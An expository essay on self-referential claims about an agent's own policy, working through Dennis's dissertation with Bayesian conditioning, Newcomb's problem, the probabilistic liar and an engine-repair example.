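# Self-referential claims about an agent's own policy, and why standard Bayesian models cannot state them directly

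## Background: policies, worlds and Bayesian belief

A self-referential claim is a claim about how an agent's own way of acting will fare in the world. People often make such claims. For example, someone might tell a friend who plans to trade shares, "you are unlikely to make money on the stock market". A friend who trusts the speaker can act on this immediately by leaving their savings in the bank. Dennis (2023) uses this example in a doctoral dissertation, *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, to ask what an artificial agent could do with the same sentence. The claim concerns the friend's plans and the market together, but the speaker has told the friend nothing about prices, companies or other traders. The claim is useful largely because the speaker need not explain why the plans will fail.

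A standard artificial agent has no obvious place to represent a claim about its own policy. It assigns probabilities to states of the world, calculates how well each of its possible plans would do, and picks the best one. Its estimate of its own chances is an output of that calculation. Whether the estimate could also be an input depends on the details of the agent's design, which comes from decision theory and the Bayesian account of belief.

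### Decision problems, policies and worlds

Dennis models a decision using a finite set Θ of unknown parameters, a finite set A of actions, and a utility function U that assigns a number to every pair of an action and a parameter. Each parameter θ specifies all the facts the agent does not know, such as which part of an engine has broken.

The agent chooses a policy, written σ, which is a probability distribution over the actions. (Dennis mostly uses the word "strategy", with the same meaning.) A policy may put all its weight on one action, in which case it is deterministic, or it may leave the action partly to chance. A world, written w, is in turn a probability distribution over the parameters. If the facts are settled, the world puts all its weight on a single θ; if chance plays a part in them, it spreads the weight. The expected utility of a policy in a world is the average of the utilities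 of all the action–parameter pairs, with each pair weighted by its probability:

U(σ, w) = Σₐ Σ_θ σ(a) · w(θ) · U(a, θ)

In the game "guess the bit", for example, an agent guesses whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. A correct guess earns a utility of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. Let p be the probability that the policy guesses 0, and q the probability that the bit is 0. The guess is correct when the guess and the bit are both 0 or both 1, so the expected utility is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½). This is above ½ when the policy and the world favor the same value, and below ½ when they favor opposite values. An agent that guesses by tossing a fair coin has an expected utility of exactly ½, whatever the value of q.

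The agent usually does not know which world it is in, so its belief, written B, is a distribution over worlds. Each world is itself a distribution, so there are two layers of probability. An agent that knows the bit comes from a fair coin is certain of one world, with q = ½. An agent that knows somebody fixed the bit in advance, but has no idea how, divides its belief equally between the world with q = 1 and the world with q = 0. The two agents are in the same position when guessing the bit, because only the average value of q enters the calculation. But only the second agent can learn more about which world it is in, because new information can eliminate one of its two worlds.

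A best response to a belief is a policy with the highest expected utility given that belief. In guess the bit, an agent should always guess 0 if its average q is above one half, and always guess 1 if it is below. At exactly one half, every policy is a best response, so two agents with the same belief can both choose optimally and still behave differently. Dennis therefore gives each agent a function, opt, that maps each belief to the policy the agent adopts. The agent is optimal if opt always returns a best response, and it may break ties in any way.

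### How a Bayesian agent takes in information

A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence, and revises them by conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditioning in three steps. The agent first sets the probability of every possibility incompatible with the evidence to zero. It then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. Finally, it recomputes the probability of any broader proposition by adding up the probabilities of the possibilities in which that proposition is true.

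In one of Dennis's examples, an agent faces a broken engine with exactly one fault. It gives probability 0.9 to water in the fuel, 0.09 to a blocked air intake, 0.009 to a hole in the cylinder, 0.0009 to worn piston rings, and 0.00005 each to a bad spark plug and bad timing. If the agent learns that there is no water in the fuel, that probability drops to zero and the other five, which sum to 0.1, grow by a factor of ten. The agent now gives 0.9 to the air intake, 0.09 to the hole, 0.009 to the rings, and 0.0005 each to the spark plug and the timing. The air intake is still ten times as probable as the hole. Conditioning keeps such ratios fixed among the remaining possibilities because the evidence does not favor any of them over the others.

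Evidence often makes a possibility less likely without ruling it out. For example, a rattling noise might be common with one fault and rare with another. The agent then multiplies each possibility's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that possibility, and rescales as before. This is Bayes' rule: P(h | E) = P(E | h) · P(h) / P(E), where h is a hypothesis and E the evidence.

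The procedure works on propositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a proposition with the set of possibilities in which it is true. "There is no water in the fuel" is easy to condition on because it is false under one of the six faults and true under the other five. In the stock market example, to condition on "you will not make money", someone would first have to say which market conditions make it true, and that depends on what the friend goes on to do.

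The other feature is how much depends on the prior. The rules of probability and conditioning do not determine which prior an agent should start with, and Bayesians disagree about what else does. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, roughly that the agent spread its belief evenly unless it has a reason not to. A person who builds an artificial agent has to choose a prior, because the agent cannot run without one.

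### Why a designer must write a problem specification

The prior is one part of what Dennis calls an explicit problem specification, a formal description of a real-world problem complete enough that solving it takes only computation. A specification may be a loss function over a dataset, which scores a model's errors, or a simulator in which an agent trains by trial and error. It may also be a Markov decision process, which lists the states of a task, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. On Dennis's account, every AI method needs such a specification because an algorithm can only optimise what somebody has written down. A designer who wants a robot to walk across a room must first turn that vague aim into mathematics.

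Dennis treats the specification as a message from the designer to the machine, and compares it to a compressed photograph. A JPEG file omits most of the original detail but still looks right because viewers hardly notice what is missing. A designer must likewise leave out almost everything. The walking robot's specification needs some account of friction and gravity, but can omit the positions of all the bicycles in France.

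Dennis measures how well the designer has chosen by comparing the expected utility, in the true world, of the best possible policy and the policy that the machine computes from the specification. The difference is the specification error. It consists of underspecification error, which comes from true information that the designer left out, and misspecification error, which comes from false information that the designer included. Dennis isolates misspecification error by asking how much better the machine would have done if someone had corrected every false statement in the specification and changed nothing else.

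The guess-the-bit example illustrates the difference between underspecification and misspecification. Suppose the true probability that the bit is 0 is 0.9, so the best policy always guesses 0 and earns 0.9 on average. If the designer leaves the probability out and the machine falls back on a coin toss, it earns 0.5 on average, a loss of 0.4 through underspecification. If the designer wrongly writes 0.2, the machine always guesses 1 and earns 0.1 on average, a loss of 0.8 through misspecification. If the designer wrongly writes 0.6, there is no loss, because the machine still always guesses 0.

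When the true world in this game is close to a fair coin, a small error in the belief only slightly lowers expected utility, the measure in Dennis's own definition. If the true probability is 0.49 and the designer writes 0.51, the machine makes the wrong guess and loses 0.02 in expected utility. Dennis suggests that such an error can "dramatically reduce performance", which holds for any single value of the bit, where the payoff is either 1 or 0.

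Omissions can be equally harmless. Dennis imagines a driver whose brakes fail on a hill that ends in a cliff, with one wall to steer into after 200 metres and another after 800. The driver doesn't know the car's speed or how much damage a crash would do. Steering into the near wall is still the right choice, because the car only gets faster, so the near wall is no worse than the far one, and both are better than the cliff. A specification has to contain only the information that changes the choice of policy. A designer who knows that an agent will lose money on the stock market has such information and would like to be able to include it.

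### When the choice itself is evidence

So far, the agent's belief about the world has been the same whichever policy it considers. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires this in the usual way of setting up a decision, where the states must be independent of the acts. Some decisions do not meet this requirement, and philosophers disagree about how to handle those in which an act is a sign of a fact it does not cause.

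The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

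| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, the agent evaluates each act using the probabilities it would have after learning that it had performed that act. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and the expected payoff is $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, and the expected payoff is $11,000, so the agent takes one box. With these sums, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. This supports a remark by Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, that a predictor slightly better than chance is enough if the stakes are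 high enough. They think such problems are fairly common, and mention employers who try to predict whether an employee is trustworthy.

Under causal decision theory, the agent judges an act only by what it would cause. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the agent assigns the same probability, m, to finding the million whichever act it chooses. Taking one box is then worth m million dollars, and taking both is worth a thousand dollars more, so the agent takes both whatever m is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports that defenders of this choice want an agent to aim at a good outcome, not merely at signs of one. They grant that people who take one box end up richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some add that before the predictor looks, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though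 taking one box would still be irrational when the time came to choose.

Philosophers have not settled whether to take one box or two. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4 per cent of 931 respondents favoured two boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured one. In the 2020 survey, 31.19 per cent accepted or leaned towards one box, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

For a formal model, the whole dispute comes down to which probabilities the agent attaches to the hidden facts when it considers an act. Dennis therefore lets the belief vary with the policy. B(σ) stands for what the agent believes about the world on the supposition that it adopts σ, and a best response is a policy that maximises U(σ, B(σ)). Dennis specifies B(σ) separately for every policy, including those the agent is certain not to adopt, because ordinary conditional probability is undefined for an event of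 probability zero. Evidence X then enters by Bayes' rule with the policy held fixed throughout:

P(w | σ, X) = P(X | w, σ) · P(w | σ) / P(X | σ)

An evidential agent fits this scheme directly. Dennis represents a causal agent as an evidential agent with unusual beliefs, who treats a policy as evidence about a parameter only to the extent that deliberately changing the policy would change the parameter. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that Leonard Savage's classical theory, in which the agent is separate from its environment, can reproduce either the evidential or the causal rule, given the appropriate probabilities for each act.

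If B(σ) is the same for every σ, the two theories agree. This is the case in guess the bit as Dennis first sets it up. The agent's policy determines the guess and the world determines the bit, and before anyone makes a claim about how well the agent will do, the policy and the world carry no information about each other.

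## What a claim about one's own policy says

Suppose somebody tells an agent playing guess the bit, "you will do no better than chance". If the agent always guesses 0, the sentence is true when the bit is 1 and false when the bit is 0. If the agent always guesses 1, the reverse holds. Whether the sentence is true therefore depends on both the bit and the agent's policy. For this reason, Dennis defines a self-referential claim as a set F of pairs (σ, w), where σ is a policy and w is a world. The claim is true if F contains the pair of the agent's actual policy and the actual world.

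### A set of pairs on a grid

This table gives the expected utility of three policies in three worlds.

| | Bit is 0 | Bit is a fair coin toss | Bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Toss a coin | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always guess 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

"You will do no better than chance" is true in the seven cells that contain ½ or 0, and false in the two corners that contain 1. "The bit is 0" is true throughout the left-hand column and false everywhere else. The cells where a claim about the world alone is true always form whole columns, because a change of policy cannot make the claim true or false. For a forecast of what the agent will do, such as "you will always guess 0", they form whole rows.

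The claim about chance consists of neither. It is true in at least one cell of every column, so by itself it rules out none of the three worlds. An agent that also knows its own row can rule something out. For example, if it always guesses 0, it can conclude that the bit is not fixed at 0.

The same holds when the table includes every possible policy and world. If p is again the probability that the policy guesses 0, and q the probability that the bit is 0, the agent does no better than chance exactly when (p − ½)(q − ½) ≤ 0. The pairs (q, p) that satisfy this condition fill two diagonally opposite quarters of a square with q along the bottom and p up the side. A claim about the world fills vertical strips of the square, and a forecast fills horizontal ones.

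### How some ordinary examples fit

In the claim "you will not make that jump", the policy covers the agent's run-up and take-off, and the world covers the width of the gap and the state of the ground. One way to make the claim precise is to let F contain every policy-world pair in which the chance of landing on the far side is below one half. F then includes the policy of staying put paired with every world, since an agent that never jumps never lands on the far side. An agent that responds to the claim by staying put therefore makes it true, whatever the gap is like. Dennis's formal version of "you will be unable to fix the engine" has the same feature, because an agent that pays a mechanic has no chance of fixing the engine itself.

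Dennis illustrates "your opponent will play the same strategy as you" with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The agent gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if only the opponent cooperates, and 0 if only the agent cooperates. The unknown fact is the opponent's move, so a world, like a policy, is a probability distribution over the two moves. The claim is the set of pairs of a policy σ and a world w in which σ = w. The payoffs don't affect which pairs are in this set, so a self-referential claim need not be about success or failure, as long as its truth depends on both the policy and the world. The claim compares probabilities rather than individual moves, so two players who each toss a fair coin have the same policy even though their moves will differ half the time.

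"The world is one of the worst for your policy" pairs each policy with the worlds in which its expected utility is lowest. In the table, it pairs "always guess 0" with a bit of 1, "always guess 1" with a bit of 0, and the coin toss with all three worlds, since the coin toss does equally well in each. A world can therefore be one of the worst for a policy without being bad for it. Dennis uses this claim to represent worst-case specifications. It is slightly stronger than "you will do no better than chance". If the bit is a fair coin toss, the claim is false for an agent that always guesses 0, because that agent would do worse if the bit were 1.

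Dennis also lists "you overestimate your abilities as a stand-up comic", which is harder to fit into the definition. Two comics could perform the same routine to the same audience, one expecting applause and the other silence. Only the first could be overestimating themselves, yet the policy and the world are the same for both. The claim also depends on the comic's own estimate, which a policy–world pair does not include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* distinguishes doubting one's competence at something, such as driving a car, from doubting one's ability to reach true beliefs. "Your routine will fall flat" concerns competence and fits Dennis's definition, but "you overestimate yourself" also concerns the comic's judgment, and it may stop being true once the comic believes it and lowers the estimate.

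### Forecasts that the agent can refute

A forecast such as "you will choose action a₁" is also a set of pairs, but the agent can make it false by choosing something else. Dennis excludes such claims by requiring unilateral consistency, which means that for every policy, the claim must be true in at least one world. The forecast fails this test because no world makes it true if the agent chooses a₂. It causes particular trouble if a₁ is a dominated action, one that does worse than some alternative in every world. An agent that chooses optimally would never take a₁, so it could not both believe the forecast and fulfil it. Dennis leaves open whether there is a sensible way to reason with such claims.

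The wording of a claim can decide whether it passes. "You will do no better than chance" passes because each row of the table has a cell in which it is true. "You will do worse than chance" fails because it is false in every cell of the coin-toss row, so the agent could refute it by tossing a coin, without knowing anything about the bit.

### Claims about the agent's own credences

Philosophers have written more about a different kind of self-reference, where a claim's truth depends on the agent's credence (degree of belief) in it. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, adapts an example from William James and Hilary Greaves. James is stuck in the Alps and must leap across a chasm. He will take a proper run-up if he is confident and may stumble if he is not, so his chance of making the leap equals his credence that he will make it. It is unclear what his credence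 should be. Any credence matches the chance, but only 0 and 1 are certain to match the outcome, and only 1 guarantees he gets across.

In an example that Bowen takes from Greaves, greater confidence instead lowers the chance of success. Alice's insecure boss prefers candidates who lack confidence, so her chance of promotion is 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will be promoted. Only a credence of one half matches this chance. Bowen then changes the rule so that her chance is 1 if her credence is below one half and 0 otherwise, and under this rule no credence matches the chance.

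The general form of this puzzle is the Probabilistic Liar, named after the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". It is a proposition α that is true if and only if the agent's credence in α is below 0.5. Bowen sets out the philosopher Michael Caie's argument that α creates a conflict between two attractive requirements on a rational agent. The first is that the agent's credences obey the rules of probability. The second is that the agent can tell what its credences are, at least well enough to be more than 50 per cent confident that a credence is below 0.5 when it is, and more than 50 per cent confident that it is 0.5 or higher when it is.

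Suppose the agent's credence in α is below 0.5. By introspection, the agent is more than 50 per cent confident that its credence in α is below 0.5. That claim is equivalent to α, so the agent's credence in α is above 0.5, which contradicts the supposition. The credence must therefore be at least 0.5. By introspection again, the agent is more than 50 per cent confident that its credence in α is not below 0.5, and so that α is false. Its credences in α and not-α then add up to more than 1, which violates the rules of probability.

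Caie responds by giving up the rules of probability in such cases. If the aim is accuracy, the agent does best with a credence of 0.5 in α and 1 in its negation. At 0.5, α is false, so certainty in the negation is exactly right, and any lower credence in α would make α true. Bowen finds it implausible that rationality could require this combination. One may also doubt that accuracy should count in this way when beliefs affect the facts. In another of Greaves's examples, Emily sees a child playing in front of her while ten other children, who can read her mind, wait in a summerhouse. Each of the ten will come out with chance 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If Emily believes what she sees, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. If she disbelieves it, all ten are certain to come out, and she can be right about all of them. Few people would conclude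 that she ought to disbelieve what she sees. Konek and Levinstein, whom Bowen cites, hold that a belief should fit the world as it is and that its effects on the world are a separate matter.

Bowen's own answer is that the agent should suspend judgment about α. Bowen represents suspended judgment by an imprecise credence, which is a set of probability functions rather than a single credence. The functions give the proposition a range of values on both sides of one half, such as 0.2 to 0.7. A single credence of one half would not represent suspended judgment, because someone with that credence in each of two independent propositions must have a credence of one quarter in their conjunction. They would then lean towards thinking the conjunction false, even though they had no view on either part. The range may run from 0 to 1, but then the agent could never narrow it by learning, because a function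 that starts at 0 or 1 stays there when the agent conditions on new evidence.

Caie assumes that the agent has a single credence in α, so the argument does not apply to an agent that suspends judgment. Bowen suggests that α is then neither true nor false. One might object that an agent without a single credence has no credence below one half, which would make α false. Bowen considers a sharper version of the problem, a proposition α* that is true if and only if every function in the agent's set gives α* a value below one half. If the agent suspends judgment, some of the functions give α* a value of at least one half, so α* is false. An agent that sees this should become confident that α* is false, but that makes α* true. Bowen replies that in this case it should be indeterminate which set represents the agent's attitude, and that an imprecise version of Caie's introspection requirement is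 too demanding. This reply weakens introspection, the requirement Caie wanted to keep, and must be repeated for each new version of the puzzle.

Logicians have also built formal languages in which such sentences can be written. Most work on probability is typed, meaning that probabilities apply only to statements that do not mention probability. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) removes this restriction by treating "has probability" as a predicate that relates the name of a sentence to a number, much as "is longer than" relates two objects. A standard result, the diagonal lemma, then yields a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". The system keeps classical logic and most of the usual rules of probability, and gives probability 1 to anything it can prove.

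The system is consistent, but it allows little introspection. Suppose one adds the axiom that if a sentence has probability 1, it is certain to have probability 1. If λ had probability 1, it would be certain that λ had probability 1, and hence certain that λ was false. λ and its negation cannot both have probability 1, so λ does not have probability 1. But that conclusion is equivalent to λ, so the system has proved λ and must give it probability 1, which is a contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues show that the corresponding axiom for probabilities below 1 also leads to a contradiction. They can consistently add the converse of the first axiom, under which any sentence that is certain to have probability 1 does have probability 1.

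Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction from much weaker assumptions, mainly that it is never rational to give any credence to a statement of the form "A, and the rational credence in A is 0". Let L be a sentence equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0". Substituting L for A gives a sentence equivalent to L, so the rational credence in L is 0. That proves L, but a rational agent should not give zero credence to something it can prove. Others look for an interpretation under which such sentences are harmless. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) extends Saul Kripke's theory of truth, developed for the ordinary liar sentence, to languages with probabilities. *Self-referential probability* (2016) also notes the close connection between these sentences and cases like James's leap, where confidence affects the outcome.

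None of this directly provides a way to state a claim about a policy. The language of Cieśliński and colleagues has no symbols for actions or payoffs, although they allow that empirical vocabulary could be added. Truth also depends on belief in a different way. In Dennis's definition, an agent's beliefs affect the truth of a claim only through the policy it adopts, so if two agents with different beliefs adopt the same policy in the same world, the claim is true of both or of neither. The Probabilistic Liar can be true for one of them and false for the other, because its truth depends directly on the agent's beliefs. James's leap can be described in either way. If his policy is the run-up he takes, then "you will make it" is a claim about a policy and a world, and his confidence matters because it changes the run-up.

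### Why the claim must survive being heard

A set of pairs does not specify whether the claim is about the agent's policy before or after it hears the claim. Suppose the bit is fixed in advance, and the agent thinks it is 0 with probability 0.6, so it plans to guess 0. A speaker who knows the bit tells the agent, "you were about to guess wrong". The agent concludes that the bit is 1, changes its guess and wins. The speaker's claim is true only of the old plan. Dennis compares claims of this kind to riddles.

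People who give advice usually mean it to cover what the listener does after hearing it. A friend who hears "you are unlikely to make money on the stock market" could take it as a remark about the shares they had in mind, and buy different ones. The speaker would reply that the new plan will fail too. Dennis therefore takes the claim to be about what the agent does after updating on it. Following the philosopher Adam Elga, Schechter draws a parallel distinction between learning what one's credence should have been before learning this very fact and learning what it should be now. In the first case, taking the new fact into account may change the credence again.

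The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let B be the agent's belief before it hears the claim and B′ its belief afterwards, and recall that opt(B) is the policy the agent adopts when it believes B. For simplicity, suppose that neither belief varies with the policy. If the claim is about the old plan, the agent keeps only the worlds w for which

(opt(B), w) ∈ F

and rescales their probabilities to get B′. If the claim is about the policy the agent will actually adopt, it must keep the worlds for which

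(opt(B′), w) ∈ F

This is circular, because the agent needs B′ to work out its policy and its policy to work out which worlds to keep in B′. In the example above, the speaker might say "you will guess wrong, even after hearing this". If the agent settles on 1, the claim implies that the bit is 0, so it should guess 0. If it settles on 0, the claim implies that the bit is 1, so it should guess 1. An agent that considers only these two guesses will keep switching between them. With other claims, or if the agent can randomise, there may be a belief and a policy that are consistent with each other, known as a fixed point.

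The circularity resembles the one in the Probabilistic Liar, but here beliefs affect the set of worlds the claim allows only through the choice of action. A claim about a policy can therefore be harmless in more cases, because many changes in belief don't change the best action and so don't change that set.

### A borderline case

To avoid these complications, someone might say "this engine cannot be fixed with these tools". This sounds like a fact about the engine, and Dennis says it would persuade an overconfident friend not to try. But it also mentions what somebody can do, so it might seem to be about the agent.

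Under the definition, "this engine cannot be fixed" is a claim about the world. It means that every available policy would fail, so its truth does not depend on which one the agent adopts, and on a grid it would fill whole columns. This also holds if "cannot" means only that this particular agent lacks the strength or skill to fix it. The sentence is then partly about the agent, but only about its abilities, which stay the same whatever it chooses to do. "You will not fix this engine" is different because it concerns only the policy that the agent adopts. It could be true even if the agent was able to make the right repair but was going to try the wrong one.

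The claim about the tools implies the claim about the policy, but not the reverse. The table for guess the bit shows how much stronger a claim about the world has to be. "You will do no better than chance" is true in every row of only one column, where the bit is a fair coin toss. If the speaker knows that somebody fixed the bit in advance, "nobody can do better than chance at this" is false, even when the agent is about to guess wrong. In Dennis's engine example, the agent could repair every possible fault, so "this engine cannot be fixed with these tools" is also false and would persuade the friend only by misleading them.

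## Why a prior over worlds cannot take the claim as an input

A speaker can tell a friend "you will not fix the engine" without wanting to mislead them. A friend who trusts the speaker can accept this and call a mechanic. Dennis argues that a standard Bayesian agent cannot accept the claim in the same way, however reliable the speaker is, because the agent cannot condition on it.

### The argument

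The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's prior assigns probabilities to worlds and to nothing else.
2. The agent computes its chance of success from its beliefs about the world and a policy.
3. The agent can condition only on something its prior covers, which here means a set of worlds.
4. A self-referential claim is a set of policy–world pairs that does not reduce to a set of worlds.

Therefore, nobody can give the agent the claim as an input. A designer can only change the agent's beliefs about the world and leave the agent to work out that it will fail.

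The first premise describes the usual way of setting up a decision. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* defines acts as what an agent can directly control and states as contingencies beyond its control. The agent therefore chooses the row of a table and the state of the world determines the column, so a prior over the columns leaves out the rows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) finds a similar division in most of the best current theories of rational agency. Its main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent outside its environment. Such theories tend not to model self-referential reasoning, because the agent is not part of what it reasons about. Dennis adds that a belief consisting only of a distribution over worlds implicitly assumes that the policy and the world are independent.

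The second premise makes the agent's view of its own chances a derived self-belief. In symbols, an agent with belief B that considers policy σ calculates

P(success | σ) = Σ_w B(w) · P(success | σ, w)

The designer can choose B but cannot set the left-hand side separately, because B and σ together determine it. Dennis contrasts two things a designer might want to tell an agent. "Acceleration due to gravity is between 9 and 10 metres per second per second" removes some worlds, but "You are overconfident as an investor" does not indicate which worlds to remove.

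The third premise follows because conditioning requires the evidence to be a set of possible worlds. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern call such a set an event and describe conditioning as by far the most common way to update when the information is an event.

Some information does not pick out a set of worlds to condition on. In a problem the philosopher Bas van Fraassen published in 1981, Judy Benjamin is lost in a region divided into Blue and Red territory. Each territory has two areas, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Headquarters tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in the Headquarters Company area. The message rules out none of the four areas, so she has no set of areas to condition on.

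One well-known alternative, minimum relative entropy, picks, from the distributions that fit the message, the one closest to the old distribution by a particular measure. It raises her probability of being in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.53, although the message was only about Red territory. Grünwald and Halpern consider this paradoxical. They prefer to condition in a larger space that also includes what headquarters might have said, and in one such space each Blue area keeps its probability of one quarter.

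Whether a piece of information is an event depends on the space of possibilities. "You will not fix the engine" is an event if each possibility pairs a plan with a fault, but not if the possibilities are only engine faults. The argument that a prior cannot take the claim as an input therefore applies only to agents whose prior covers just the faults.

The fourth premise holds even if the agent knows its own plan. Given the plan, the claim determines a set of faults, but conditioning on that set may change the plan and therefore the set.

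### Reasoning from failure back to the model

Dennis explains what the standard model lacks with the saying "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens". Given "if A, then B", modus ponens is the inference from A to B, and modus tollens is the inference from not-B to not-A. Suppose A is "my picture of this engine is right" and B is "I can fix it". A standard agent starts with its picture of the engine and infers that it can fix it, but it has no way to start from "I cannot fix it" and infer that its picture is wrong.

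A standard agent does revise its beliefs if it tries a repair and the engine still won't start, because the failed repair is evidence about the engine. But it cannot draw the same conclusion in advance from what someone tells it. This limitation matters when the agent has only one attempt, or when failure has serious consequences.

In the stock market example, a designer knows that an agent will lose money by trading. The designer can explain why the agent's current strategy will fail, but the agent can then adopt another, which the designer must also discredit. If the agent could accept the claim "you will not make money", it could look for the mistake itself, which could save the designer from discrediting each strategy in turn. Dennis suggests that the agent might infer, for example, that other traders are already using its strategy.

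Dennis also proposes an agent that tracks its own record. If its last 100 attempts to make money on the stock market had failed, it would believe that it could not make money there, even without knowing why. Other suggestions come from AI safety, where it is often easier to notice a failure than to fix it. If a designer worries that a system will trust its own estimate of the goal too much, the designer could have it believe that it is unlikely to be right when it ignores a direct command. A system whose training left its goal ambiguous could believe that it has probably picked the wrong one. Dennis does not present these as full solutions, since someone would still have to build a system that acts effectively on such beliefs.

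### The engine example

In Dennis's engine example, a car breaks down near a junkyard on the way to an important event. The agent has time to try one repair using spare parts, or it can pay a mechanic who is certain to fix the car. A working engine is worth 25 and a failed repair is worth 0. The mechanic costs 5, so paying is worth 20. If the agent thinks a repair will work with probability s, it values the repair at 25s. The two options are equally good when s is 0.8, so the agent will attempt the repair only if s is at least 0.8.

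The engine has exactly one of six faults, and each fault has one repair that always fixes it. The agent has the prior described earlier: 0.9 for water in the fuel, 0.09 for the air intake, 0.009 for the cylinder, 0.0009 for the rings, and 0.00005 each for the spark plug and the timing. The real fault is bad timing. The agent values draining the fuel at 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, so it prefers this to the mechanic. Draining the fuel doesn't fix the timing, so the agent gets 0.

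Now suppose the speaker says "you will not fix the engine" and the agent takes this to be about its present plan. It removes water from the list and rescales the other probabilities, which raises the probability of the air intake to 0.9. Its new plan is to clear the air intake, and it is exactly as confident as before. It accepts that the speaker was right about the old plan but does not believe the new one will fail, so the speaker has to repeat the claim.

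| Times the agent has heard the claim | Most probable fault | Probability | Value of the best repair | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Water in the fuel | 0.9 | 22.5 | Drain the fuel |
| 1 | Blocked air intake | 0.9 | 22.5 | Clear the intake |
| 2 | Hole in the cylinder | 0.9 | 22.5 | Repair the hole |
| 3 | Worn piston rings | 0.9 | 22.5 | Replace the rings |
| 4 | Bad spark plug or bad timing | 0.5 each | 12.5 | Pay the mechanic |

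The agent's confidence stays at 0.9 after each of the first three rounds because Dennis chose a prior in which each of the first four faults is nine times as probable as all the later ones combined. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but other priors could produce the same pattern. Whenever one fault is much more probable than the others that remain, ruling it out can leave the agent just as sure of the next.

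Dennis gets a better result by having the agent apply the claim to every plan it considers, which is one of two ways to make the claim precise. The claim is now that the agent has at most an even chance of fixing the engine itself:

F = {(σ, w) : P(the agent fixes the engine itself | σ, w) ≤ ½}

When the agent considers draining the fuel, it must set aside any world in which draining the fuel has more than an even chance of working. In this example, the fault determines whether each repair works, so the agent sets aside the world in which the fault is water. Draining the fuel is then worth 0, and by the same reasoning, so is each of the other five repairs. Paying is still worth 20, so the agent pays after hearing the claim only once.

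The six-fault model leaves out the main reason for using such a claim. A speaker who knew that the timing was off could say so, and the agent would then adjust the timing and earn 25 instead of the 20 it earns by paying the mechanic. "You will not fix the engine" is most useful to a speaker who knows that the agent will fail but does not know what is wrong, or who would need hours to explain it.

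### A coin toss that gets around the claim

Dennis's general model allows an agent to randomise, but the engine example compares only the seven unrandomised choices. Once the agent can randomise, paying is no longer its best option. Suppose it tosses a fair coin, draining the fuel on heads and paying the mechanic on tails. If the fault is water, its chance of fixing the engine itself is one half. If the fault is anything else, the chance is zero. The claim is therefore true of this plan in every world, and the agent has no reason to set any world aside. It still thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the fault is water, so it values the coin toss at

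½ × 22.5 + ½ × 20 = 21.25

This is more than the 20 it gets by paying, which is odd because draining the fuel is worth 0 on its own after the claim. If an agent's belief about the world is the same whichever policy it considers, the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts, so a mixture can never beat the best of them. Here the agent's belief depends on its policy. It rules out water if it is certain to drain the fuel, but not if it drains the fuel only half the time.

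The coin toss satisfies the wording of the claim but not its purpose. The agent puts its own chance of fixing the engine at 0.45, as the claim requires, but only because it might not try. It is as confident as before that draining the fuel would work. Since the real fault is bad timing, the coin toss is actually worth only 10.

A different wording closes the loophole. Suppose the speaker says, "if you try, you will probably fail". For each policy, the agent must now keep only the worlds in which

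P(the agent fixes the engine itself | σ, w) ≤ ½ · P(the agent tries | σ)

If the agent tosses the coin, it tries half the time, so its chance of fixing the engine can be at most one quarter. If the fault were water, the chance would be one half, so the agent must rule out water. The coin toss is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 20 = 10, and paying is better.

If the agent tries a repair with any probability t and pays otherwise, its attempts can succeed at most half the time in any world it keeps, so they are worth at most 12.5 on average. The whole policy is worth at most 12.5t + 20(1 − t), or 20 − 7.5t. This is below 20 unless t is zero, so under this wording, always paying is the best available policy.

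Dennis does not discuss this loophole. The dissertation comes closest in a version of guess the bit where the agent may abstain and the claim is "if you guess you will most likely guess the wrong bit". But the formula for this claim limits the overall chance of a correct guess, counting the times the agent abstains, so an agent could satisfy it in every world by abstaining half the time. The conditional wording matches the meaning of the English sentence.

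### Choosing a prior that implies the claim

One objection to the impossibility argument is that a designer could choose a prior from which the agent would derive the right belief. This is easy in the engine example. If the agent gives each fault a probability of one sixth, its best repair is worth about 4.2, and it pays the mechanic.

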